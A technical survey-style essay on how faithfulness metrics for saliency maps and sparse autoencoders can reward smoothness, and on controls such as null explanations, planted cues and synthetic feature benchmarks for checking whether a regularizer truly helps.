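*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) includes a random dictionary as a control. Its encoder is random but has the same number of latents and the same sparsity as the trained one, and both dictionaries give more weight to rare latents. The task is to match corresponding items, such as terms from formal mathematics, by comparing their active latents. Each item scores 1 if its correct match ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, and the final score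 is the average over all items.

The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. In formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55. The random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations on every task, so sparsity alone did not help. The researchers set the criterion for success in advance, so they could not choose a favorable one afterwards. Training an encoder with a frozen decoder would be a useful further control, to test whether the SAE also needs learned directions to do well at matching.

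## Evaluation scores that reward smoothness

When researchers report that smoothing made a saliency map more faithful, they usually mean that a score improved. These scores can be misleading, just as weak tests can make a partly random dictionary look nearly as good as a trained one. Some scores improve when a program blurs the map without using the network, and others improve when the map gets noisier.

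### Deletion and unfamiliar images

In a deletion test, the network's output can fall sharply even if the network didn't need the missing pixels, contrary to the test's assumption. An image full of holes is unlike anything in the training set, and this difference, which statisticians call a distribution shift, can make the network fail by itself.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information about the label, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

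A deletion test can give a good score to the worst possible ranking. Hooker and colleagues made artificial data in which each example had 16 numbers, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless numbers first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy still fell quickly as they removed numbers in that order. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless numbers were gone.

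### Removing pixels and retraining

Their proposed test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), does the same with photographs. A program computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average color and trains new networks on the altered images. A map scores better when the new networks are less accurate. The table gives their accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed from the images in Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (pictures of dishes). Accuracy on intact images was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food 101.

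| Pixels removed first | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edges, found without the network | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Highest raw gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Highest SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| Highest squared SmoothGrad | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Highest VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

By this test, SmoothGrad is worse than the raw gradient and much worse than choosing pixels at random. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad are far better than all three. The ImageNet results were similar, with an accuracy of 11.1% for squared SmoothGrad and 10.4% for VarGrad.

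Part of SmoothGrad's poor result may come from the signs of its scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so a pixel that strongly lowers the class score came last and stayed in the image. Smilkov and colleagues displayed absolute values for ImageNet, which would have put such a pixel near the top. Squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, and squaring the raw gradient made it slightly better than random. But that gain is much too small to explain the results of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods "appear to remove whole objects", while the others removed scattered pixels. They did not explain why this helped.

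ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the retrained network may use parts of the image that the original ignored. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the damaged dataset, which is related to, but different from, what the original network used.

### Reading the label from the holes

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes it. But this leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the picture. Accuracy stays high, so the map scores poorly even though it marked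 the right pixels.

Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbors get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. Where neighbors are missing too, the program solves for all the missing values together.

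The new filling made the test more consistent. Methods should rank in the same order whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with a constant filling and 0.61 with the new one. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings with the new filling, so ROAD skips it and takes less than 1% of the computing time of the test with retraining.

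Rong and colleagues also compared four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, removing up to half of the pixels, most important first. The SmoothGrad version came last when a constant replaced the removed pixels and first with the new filling, while the VarGrad version fell from second place to last. The ranking of these methods can therefore depend on how the test fills in the removed pixels.

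### What filtering a finished map cannot add

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, asked whether a map's score can improve when the map contains no more information about the network. They relied on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which holds that anything computed from a message alone cannot contain more information about the message's source than the message does.

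Here the message is the finished saliency map A. Its source is Z, which stands for the network together with the saliency method. A filter turns A into a new map Ã without access to the network, the label or the image. Song and colleagues prove that

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I(Z; A | X) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the map reveals about Z to someone who already has the image X. Blurring a finished map can therefore preserve or destroy information about the network, but never add any.

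Song and colleagues show that a score can still improve, using an image of two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct label is the value of the first pixel. In half of the cases the map scores the pixels (2, 1), marking the first as more important, and in the other half it scores them (1, 2), marking the second. The map shows which case holds, so it carries one bit about Z.

Suppose ROAR removes the higher-scoring pixel. If that is the first pixel, the label is gone and a retrained classifier can only guess, so it is right half the time. If it is the second, the label is still visible and the classifier is always right. Its average accuracy is 75%.

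Now a filter replaces the first score with the sum of both scores, and the second with that sum minus 0.5. The result is (3, 2.5) in every case, so the filtered map has lost its only bit of information, the value of Z. But it always ranks the first pixel higher, so ROAR always removes the label and accuracy falls to 50%, which improves the map's score.

The filter succeeds because it has a good prior about the dataset and favors the pixel that determines the label, whether or not the network relies on that pixel. Blurring could work the same way in photographs, where the evidence for a label often lies in patches.

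### Blocks, blurs and total variation

Song and colleagues tested how much the shape of the removed area matters by comparing two null explanations on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed random pixels and the other removed a single rectangle at a random place. With half of each image gone, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after random pixels were removed but only 28% after a rectangle was removed. With 90% gone, the figures were 62% and 5%.

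This happens because a network can usually infer a randomly removed pixel from its neighbors. When a program removes half of the pixels at random, a missing pixel has only a 1 in 16 chance of having also lost all four direct neighbors, and Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbors in CIFAR-10. When the program removes a whole block, the pixels inside it have no direct neighbors left from which the network could infer them.

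Hooker and colleagues compared saliency maps with random pixels, which are scattered, and with edges, which are thin. They had no control that removed compact areas, so their results do not show how much of the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad came from removing whole objects and how much from choosing the right objects.

Song and colleagues then filtered finished maps, either with a slight Gaussian blur or by max-pooling, which here gives each pixel the highest value in the 3-by-3 block around it. They used three datasets, nine kinds of map, including baselines, and three removal rates, for a total of 81 comparisons. Neither filter uses any information about the network, but both almost always improved the scores. The Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, while max-pooling improved them in 74 and 76. These counts give only the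 direction of each change, and some of the changes were small.

ROAD fills in the removed pixels to hide the mask, but this doesn't remove this advantage. It may even add to it, because averaging the neighbors restores an isolated missing pixel quite accurately but fills a large hole with a featureless blend.

Across the unfiltered maps, a linear fit to the masks' total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal rate. Smoother masks were associated with lower accuracy, which counts as a better score. This correlation alone would not prove a bias, since the smoother methods might also be more faithful, but the random block and the filters show that a mask's shape can change the score independently of the network. Filtering had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, the main exception, probably because its maps are already coarse. Song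 and colleagues recommend reporting a map's total variation next to its ROAR score and not ranking methods by ROAR alone.

### When a blurred map is a better estimate

The inequality limits how much information a map contains, but not how close its scores are to the target quantity. In the earlier plateau example, the average of nine noisy scores contained no information beyond the nine scores themselves, but it was a much better estimate.

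The same can be true of a gradient. In the checkerboard example, the average over a block correctly predicts the effect of brightening the whole block, while the value at a single pixel can have the wrong sign. The raw map contains all the numbers needed for that average, but a test that ranks pixels one at a time does not combine them.

Mutual information also doesn't measure how easily people can use a map. In exact arithmetic, a program could reverse the Gaussian blur that Song and colleagues used, so the blurred map may contain as much information as the original. The theorem therefore doesn't show that blurring made these maps worse.

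It also doesn't apply to every regularizer. SmoothGrad and mask searches run the network again on altered copies of the image, so they can gain information that a single gradient lacks. FORGrad is a borderline case, because it filters a finished gradient, but Muzellec and colleagues tuned its cut-off on the network's outputs.

Blurring can therefore improve a map's ROAR score for two reasons, which ROAR cannot distinguish. The blurred map may more accurately mark the regions the network relies on, or its new shape may cause ROAR to destroy more information in any photograph.

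### Scores that favor grain

Deletion tests without retraining can instead favor scattered maps. Srinivas and Fleuret found that blacking out random pixels changed the output of a VGG-16 about as much as blacking out the pixels that several saliency methods ranked highest. Scattered black pixels create many artificial edges, which easily disrupt the network's output. ROAR favors compact shapes because retrained networks adapt to these edges, so only the missing information lowers their accuracy.

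Srinivas and Fleuret responded by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and measuring how little the output changed. This reduces the influence of artifacts, but it probably favors maps whose low scores cover one continuous background, because removing that background creates fewer edges.

They also admit that they processed their own maps to suit the test. Taking absolute values, rescaling and upsampling worked well for pixel removal and ROAR on photographs. In another test, which turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing the right pixels, the maps did much better with upsampling alone, because the signs of the scores mattered. They advise practitioners to choose the processing based on the metrics that matter for their application. That is sensible when the metric measures what the user needs, but it also means a good score partly reflects the choice of processing.

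Fidelity scores can favor grain too, as when scattered random pixels beat random blobs on μFidelity in Muzellec and colleagues' control experiment.

The weight-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues has a similar bias when researchers use it to rank methods by how dissimilar their maps become. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the usual similarity measure, SSIM. For two patches A and B with the same average brightness, and leaving out small constants, it equals

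2 · cov(A, B) / (var(A) + var(B))

The covariance in the numerator measures how far the two patches rise and fall together, and the variances measure how much each one fluctuates. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the similarity is 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to each patch leaves the covariance at 0.5 but raises both variances to 4, so the similarity drops to 0.125. The maps now appear far more sensitive to the network's weights, although only the noise has changed. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, the expected similarity is lowest for maps that are unrelated to each other, such as pure noise.

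They add that a faithful map should not change completely. If only the later layers are random, the early layers still don't respond to the same parts of the image, such as the smooth surface of a lake, so those parts should keep their low scores. In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry signals around the randomized layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still clearly correlated with the original ones, so much of the explanation should stay the same.

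In experiments by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomization test but clearly beat raw gradients and integrated gradients on a faithfulness test. That test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image, up to 15 pixels wide, with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. However, blurring changes an image most at its edges, which guided backpropagation highlights, so this test may have its own bias. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomization only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the original finding about guided backpropagation, but it removes one reason to prefer a raw gradient over a smoother map.

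### Newer scores

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tried to avoid both unfamiliar images and information leaks through the shape of the mask. They fine-tune the network on images with random parts missing and use that same network to test every saliency method. The network learns to handle missing parts but cannot learn the typical shape of any one method's masks. The test removes a random selection of the highest-ranked pixels, never a larger share of the image than was missing during fine-tuning.

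To check the new score, Zheng and colleagues took maps from squared SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM and replaced more and more of each with noise. A good score should rank the maps from least to most noisy. The table shows how well each score did this when calculated by removing the most important pixels. A value of 1 means the expected order and −1 the reverse, which is the opposite of the paper's sign convention.

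| Score | Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best, although it was imperfect for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. In that case, ROAR almost always ranked the noisier maps higher, so it doesn't always favor smoothness. Leakage may be the reason, because a retrained network could predict the label from a clean Grad-CAM mask but not from a noisy one. The experiment can't determine whether F-Fidelity favors smooth maps, because it treats the less noisy map as better in every case, and a score that simply rewarded smoothness could pass.

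In a vision transformer, a program can remove a patch without painting over it by blocking other patches from attending to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this with ordinary fillings on a classifier of breast MRI scans. With black patches, the average confidence during deletion (lower is better) was 0.346 to 0.358 for six saliency methods and 0.355 for a random ranking, so the test hardly distinguished the methods from the random ranking. With blocked attention, the methods scored 0.336 to 0.417 and the random ranking 0.512. The order of the best two methods also depended on the filling. Blocking attention is a clear improvement over black patches, though the study used one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The study did not test whether blurring a map would improve its score.

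*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of extremely large images, corrects two other faults. The evidence in such an image can cover less than 0.01% of its area, so a deletion test with equal steps removes all the evidence in the first step and cannot show whether the map ranked it first. The paper therefore uses a logarithmic scale, which starts with much smaller steps. It also changes the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the annotated object. In a map made of flat blocks, many pixels can tie for the highest score. If a hit by any of them counted, a uniform map would get a perfect score, so the paper's version picks one tied pixel at random.

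None of these changes has made rankings of saliency methods dependable. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) considers such rankings untrustworthy because the existing measures are so sensitive to arbitrary design choices. Methods also still receive different smoothing in recent comparisons. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, compare methods using deletion and ROAD. They run integrated gradients and SmoothGrad in their standard form, while the maps of a competing method called DAVE go through a Gaussian and a bilateral filter by default. Such filters are a legitimate part of a method, but without scores for DAVE's unfiltered maps, a reader can't tell how much of its result comes from the filters.

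## Controls that show whether a regularizer helped

A smoothed map can score higher because it describes the network better or because the metric gives higher scores to maps with that shape. Six steps, taken in order, help distinguish these two causes.

1. Name the target quantity before making any maps. A smoothed map can estimate one quantity well and another badly, so a researcher who picks the quantity afterwards can usually find one that smoothing improved.
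2. Vary the regularizer's strength from zero to far too strong, and report the score at every setting. A single comparison gives no idea of where the benefit ends.
3. Apply the same regularizer to null explanations and subtract their gain, which can't come from information about the network.
4. Choose the strength with one score and report the result on another. Tuning by itself tends to raise the first score, as with FORGrad's cut-off.
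5. Run the method on networks whose true explanation the researcher knows. Other scores only stand in for the truth.
6. Check whether people predict the network's output better, including on inputs it gets wrong. Readers can misunderstand even an accurate map.

A target should be specific enough that a map can be wrong about it. One example is how much blurring a given 16-by-16-pixel patch lowers the "gazelle" score. Another possible target is soundness, which Gupta and colleagues used to judge masks.

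### Varying the strength

The table uses the noisy scores from the earlier example of the plateau and the single pixel, where each raw score has a random error with variance 1. It gives the expected squared error at the center of a 9-by-9 patch of height 1 and at a lone pixel of height 3, as the averaging block gets wider.

| Width of the block | Error, patch | Error, lone pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
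| 3 | 0.11 | 7.22 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 8.33 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 8.79 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 8.92 |

For the patch, the error is lowest when the block is as wide as the patch, and it rises again once the block includes surrounding pixels. Any smoothing increases the error for the lone pixel. Researchers don't know these errors for a real network, so they plot a score instead. If the score keeps improving after the filter has turned every map into nearly the same broad blob, the score is biased toward smooth maps.

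### Subtracting the gain of a null explanation

In a hypothetical example, smoothing raises the average score of a network's real maps from 0.23 to 0.37, and that of random maps from 0.10 to 0.21. The real maps gain 0.14, but the random maps gain 0.11 without any information about the network, which leaves a gain of 0.03 to credit to the network.

Even the remaining 0.03 could be due to chance. If the errors in the four averages are independent and each average has a standard error of 0.01, the remainder has a standard error of 0.02. Scoring all the maps on the same photographs usually makes the comparison more precise, because differences between easy and hard photographs partly cancel.

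Such gains are common, as Song and colleagues found when they blurred finished maps. But subtracting the null map's gain from the real map's assumes that smoothing improves the null map as much as it would improve the real map through shape alone. A random map often highlights empty sky, where restoring a whole patch helps the network less than restoring a patch of the animal. The null map's gain may therefore be too small, which makes the remainder too large.

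A closer null is the map the same method made for a different photograph. It has similar grain and also tends to highlight the center, but it doesn't show what the network used in the photograph being explained. A cautious researcher can try several nulls and subtract the largest gain among them. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries can serve as nulls for sparse dictionaries, and the random network in the swap test can provide one for feature visualization.

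### Reporting a second score

A second score is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's bias. ROAR and ROAD, for instance, are both biased toward blurred maps.

Scores can also disagree because they are noisy. Chanin compared how different scores rank the same sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four SAEs with very different settings, but only 0.08 for four that differed in one setting. Two versions of the same probing test, one using a single latent and the other ten, even tended to rank the four similar SAEs in opposite orders. A researcher tuning a penalty compares SAEs about this similar, so a change in the second score means little without repeated training runs.

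### Forcing the network to use a planted cue

The strongest check uses a network in which researchers have planted the true explanation. Adding a cue to the training images isn't enough, because the network may not learn to use it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built a dataset and networks meant to have known differences in feature importance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network trained to recognize backgrounds could always rely on the background alone, even if a foreground object also predicted the label.

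Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random and added a cue to every image with the positive label. A network could then do better than guessing only by using the cue. The cues were a blurred border, a darkened center, a stripe of shifted color, a stripe with random pixels and a small watermark. A network can also rely on the absence of a watermark, so the researchers counted as correct every place where the cue could have appeared.

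Of 100 networks trained this way, about 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map of such a network should put nearly all of its total score in the cue's region, but none of the five methods tested, which included raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features by a rule from game theory. It put 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have put 40% there. The networks must have relied more on the cue as they became more accurate during training, but most methods' scores for the region rose only slightly or fluctuated.

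Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real network. The researcher trains other networks that must use known features, then checks that the planned method highlights those features. To test a regularizer, the dry run should also include the same method with the regularizer switched off.

### Hidden tags and blurred backgrounds

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of ten dog breeds. Each cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) appeared in only one class, such as children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and required the network to switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. Comparison networks,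 trained without the cue, switched less than 10% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues then scored how closely each map resembled a correct map that marks only the tag, where identical maps score 1. Maps from the comparison networks serve as null explanations, because those networks received the same tagged images but did not rely on the tag.

| Images | Map | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag | Difference |
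|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Raw gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Knees | Raw gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Dogs | Raw gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The maps looked almost as correct when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it, and for dogs the raw gradient's maps looked more correct when the network ignored it. Testing only the networks that relied on the tag would have hidden this, because both methods seem to find the tag fairly well in those networks. SmoothGrad increased the difference between the two groups of networks for hands and dogs and reduced it for knees. Each change is between 0.04 and 0.08, with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the experiment shows no consistent benefit from smoothing.

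With the blurred background, similarity to the correct map on hand images was only 0.21 for the raw gradient and 0.20 for SmoothGrad. On the other images, it was at most 0.30 for either method. A background is a large region, so it should suit a smoothness prior, but SmoothGrad did not reliably highlight it.

A user who doesn't suspect a tag may have no tagged image to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of images without the cue did not reliably reveal the problem. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation in this situation and suggests that some may be effective.

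### Regions that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested smoothing. They put four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid, 448 pixels wide, and measured what share of a map's positive scores fell on the photograph that matched the class. The four shares add up to 100%, so a map unrelated to the network averages 25% over the four positions, however blurred it is. Smoothness alone therefore does not raise the average score.

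In an ordinary network, raw maps made by multiplying the gradient by the image did poorly, with positive scores almost as often in the wrong photographs as in the right one. Blurring the finished maps of a VGG11 network helped a lot, and wider filters helped more. Integrated gradients maps smoothed with the widest filter, 257 pixels across, beat Grad-CAM.

For example, suppose the scores in the right photograph alternate between 3 and −1, and those in the other three between 1 and −3. If only positive scores count, the right photograph gets 50% of the total. Averaging neighboring pixels leaves 1 in the right photograph and −1 in the others, so its share rises to 100%. The averages are meaningful because, in a piecewise linear network, gradient times image gives each pixel's contribution to the output, apart from constant terms, and a blur adds up the contributions of a neighborhood.

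The benefit depended on the network. Smoothing gradient times image gave no systematic improvement for a ResNet18 or for VGG11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalization disrupts the signs of the contributions and moves information into the constant terms, which the map leaves out. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports similar results with VGG19 and ResNet152.

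In an ordinary grid, a dog in one corner can raise the network's score for a similar breed in another, so the matching photograph may not be the only one that counts. Rao and colleagues therefore also passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classifier. The other three photographs could not affect that classifier's output, so any importance a map assigned to them was wrong. Raw gradients were almost perfect on this test, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Smoothing made the maps slightly worse by spreading importance across the borders between photographs. Grad-CAM did worse than in the ordinary grid. When two corners showed the same class, it highlighted both, although only one could affect the output.

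Smoothing helped identify which quarter of an ordinary grid mattered. But each quarter is a block 224 pixels wide, which suits a smoothness prior. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the scores inside the correct photograph are accurate.

### Dictionaries with known features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies of general and specific features, which lead to absorption. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

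The researchers treated each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best and scored it with F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most occurrences of the feature and rarely fires elsewhere. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

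Matryoshka SAEs led in feature recovery but reconstructed the activations poorly, so judging by reconstruction alone would have counted their nested dictionaries as a harmful constraint. Matching pursuit, a design that chooses latents one at a time to best fit what remains of the activation, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, which suggests that it was fitting accidental overlaps between features. The nested constraint helped with these data, and the Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when the researchers varied the depth of the hierarchies. But in Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had no hierarchies, TopK recovered far more features than the Matryoshka design.

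Planted features can also test the scores that researchers use for tuning. Chanin used the same artificial data to test a score called spurious correlation removal, which measures how much less a biased classifier relies on an unwanted concept after the latents linked to that concept are switched off. A perfect dictionary, built from the true directions and activations, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, the score correlated at −0.64 with how well the dictionaries matched the true directions, so tuning a sparsity penalty on that version of the score would tend to select a worse dictionary.

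### Truths that break the prior

Planted truths are most informative when they contradict the regularizer's assumption. A filter that turns everything into patches will look accurate whenever the truth is a patch, even if the raw map indicated it only weakly.

A network might output "truck" whenever 20 particular pixels are white, and a raw map might score those pixels 1 and all others 0. If the pixels form a 5-by-4 block, averaging over 3-by-3 blocks leaves all 20 at the top of the ranking. If they lie far apart, averaging spreads each score equally over nine pixels. Then 180 pixels tie for the top 20 places, and breaking the tie at random would select only about two of the right ones. A Gaussian blur would keep the peaks in the right positions but lower them, so a broad region of weaker scores could outrank them.

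A faint watermark with a pixel-sized checkerboard pattern is another hard case. Suppose the gradient alternates between 1 and −1 on the watermark and is 0.2 on the animal. The raw map ranks the watermark first by absolute value. The same 3-by-3 average shrinks the gradient's magnitude on the watermark to 0.11 and leaves the inside of the animal at 0.2, so the smoothed map ranks the animal first and would also look more convincing.

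The benchmarks with photographs hardly cover such cases. Zhou and colleagues' stripe of random pixels comes closest, since in one test they replaced only 2% to 10% of the pixels in the stripe. But they count the whole stripe as correct, so blurring the pixels together doesn't lower a map's score.

Their text experiment more clearly violates the assumption behind a regularizer. They trained models that classify beer reviews and select the words behind each decision. Such models usually have a penalty that favors unbroken passages. The researchers assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so only the articles predicted the label. They removed the penalty because the true explanation was scattered words, and nine of the ten models then selected the articles almost perfectly. Articles made up about 8% of the words, so an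 unbroken run of eight words would contain fewer than one article on average. Training the same models with the penalty would have measured how much it harms the explanations.

For a sparse dictionary, the corresponding case is a feature that is active on most inputs. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 90% of inputs and is absent from the rest. With an L0 penalty of λ per active latent, giving the feature its own latent adds an average penalty of 0.9λ. The SAE can reconstruct the feature just as perfectly with an average penalty of only 0.1λ if it stores the feature in the decoder's constant and learns a latent that fires on the other 10% of inputs and subtracts it. A reader would then find a latent for the feature's absence, and on 90% of inputs the list of active latents would omit a feature that was present.

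*SynthSAEBench* doesn't test features that are active on most inputs, because its most common feature has a base rate of 40%. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer. In its artificial data, every activation contains 5 of 100 known features plus a fixed offset. The offset acts like a feature that is always active, but the decoder's constant can represent it completely. A feature active on 90% of inputs would test the sparsity prior better, because no constant can represent it exactly.

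A regularizer that fails such a test can still be useful. Readers learn from the failure which kinds of cue the explanation can't show, and they can look for those with another method.

### Whether planted models resemble natural ones

The main objection to these tests is that success on a planted model doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary network, which may work differently. A test usually plants one strong cue that is easy to outline, whereas a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may combine many weak ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge similar limits. Their features are linear directions by design, nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, and real networks may have properties that nobody thought to include.

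They reply that the benchmark is a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when the assumptions behind SAEs hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real language model. *AttributionLab* similarly defends its fully synthetic tests as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before anyone deploys them.

This reply is convincing when the failure follows from the regularizer itself, as when a 3-by-3 average flattens a lone pixel in any network's map. It is weaker when the failure could come from an oddity of the artificial data, such as features that overlap more than a real model's do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly address this by showing that their benchmark reproduces several results from real language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct poorly. They also mention InterpBench (2024), a set of partly synthetic transformers for testing circuit-finding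 methods.

Tests with planted cues can be made more natural, but the correct answer is then less certain. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept a share r of the original labels, so the networks could use both the bird and the cue. For an almost perfectly accurate network, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP gives the cue at least 1.5 − r of the credit. With r = 0.8, a map can therefore give the cue any amount from 70% upwards, whereas with random labels it should give the cue close to 100%. Many of the maps fell outside even these wider ranges.

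How much a failure matters also depends on whether real networks use such cues. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may leave a faint texture across the whole image, and smoothing could hide such a cue.

### Testing people's predictions

Even a method that recovers planted cues may not help the people who use it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. Among people who saw no explanations, the median rating was 4. The only group that rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw scores for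 how strongly the classifier relied on named concepts. No group saw raw gradients, so the study can't isolate the effect of smoothing.

Asking people to predict the network's output, as several earlier studies did, is a more direct test, but researchers should score the network's mistakes separately. If a network classifies 80% of the images correctly, a participant who ignores the map and always names the true label will predict 80% of its outputs but none of its mistakes. To isolate the effect of smoothing, a study needs four groups, each shown one type of map: raw real, smoothed real, raw null or smoothed null. Researchers can then take the gain in prediction accuracy from smoothing real maps and subtract the gain from smoothing null maps.
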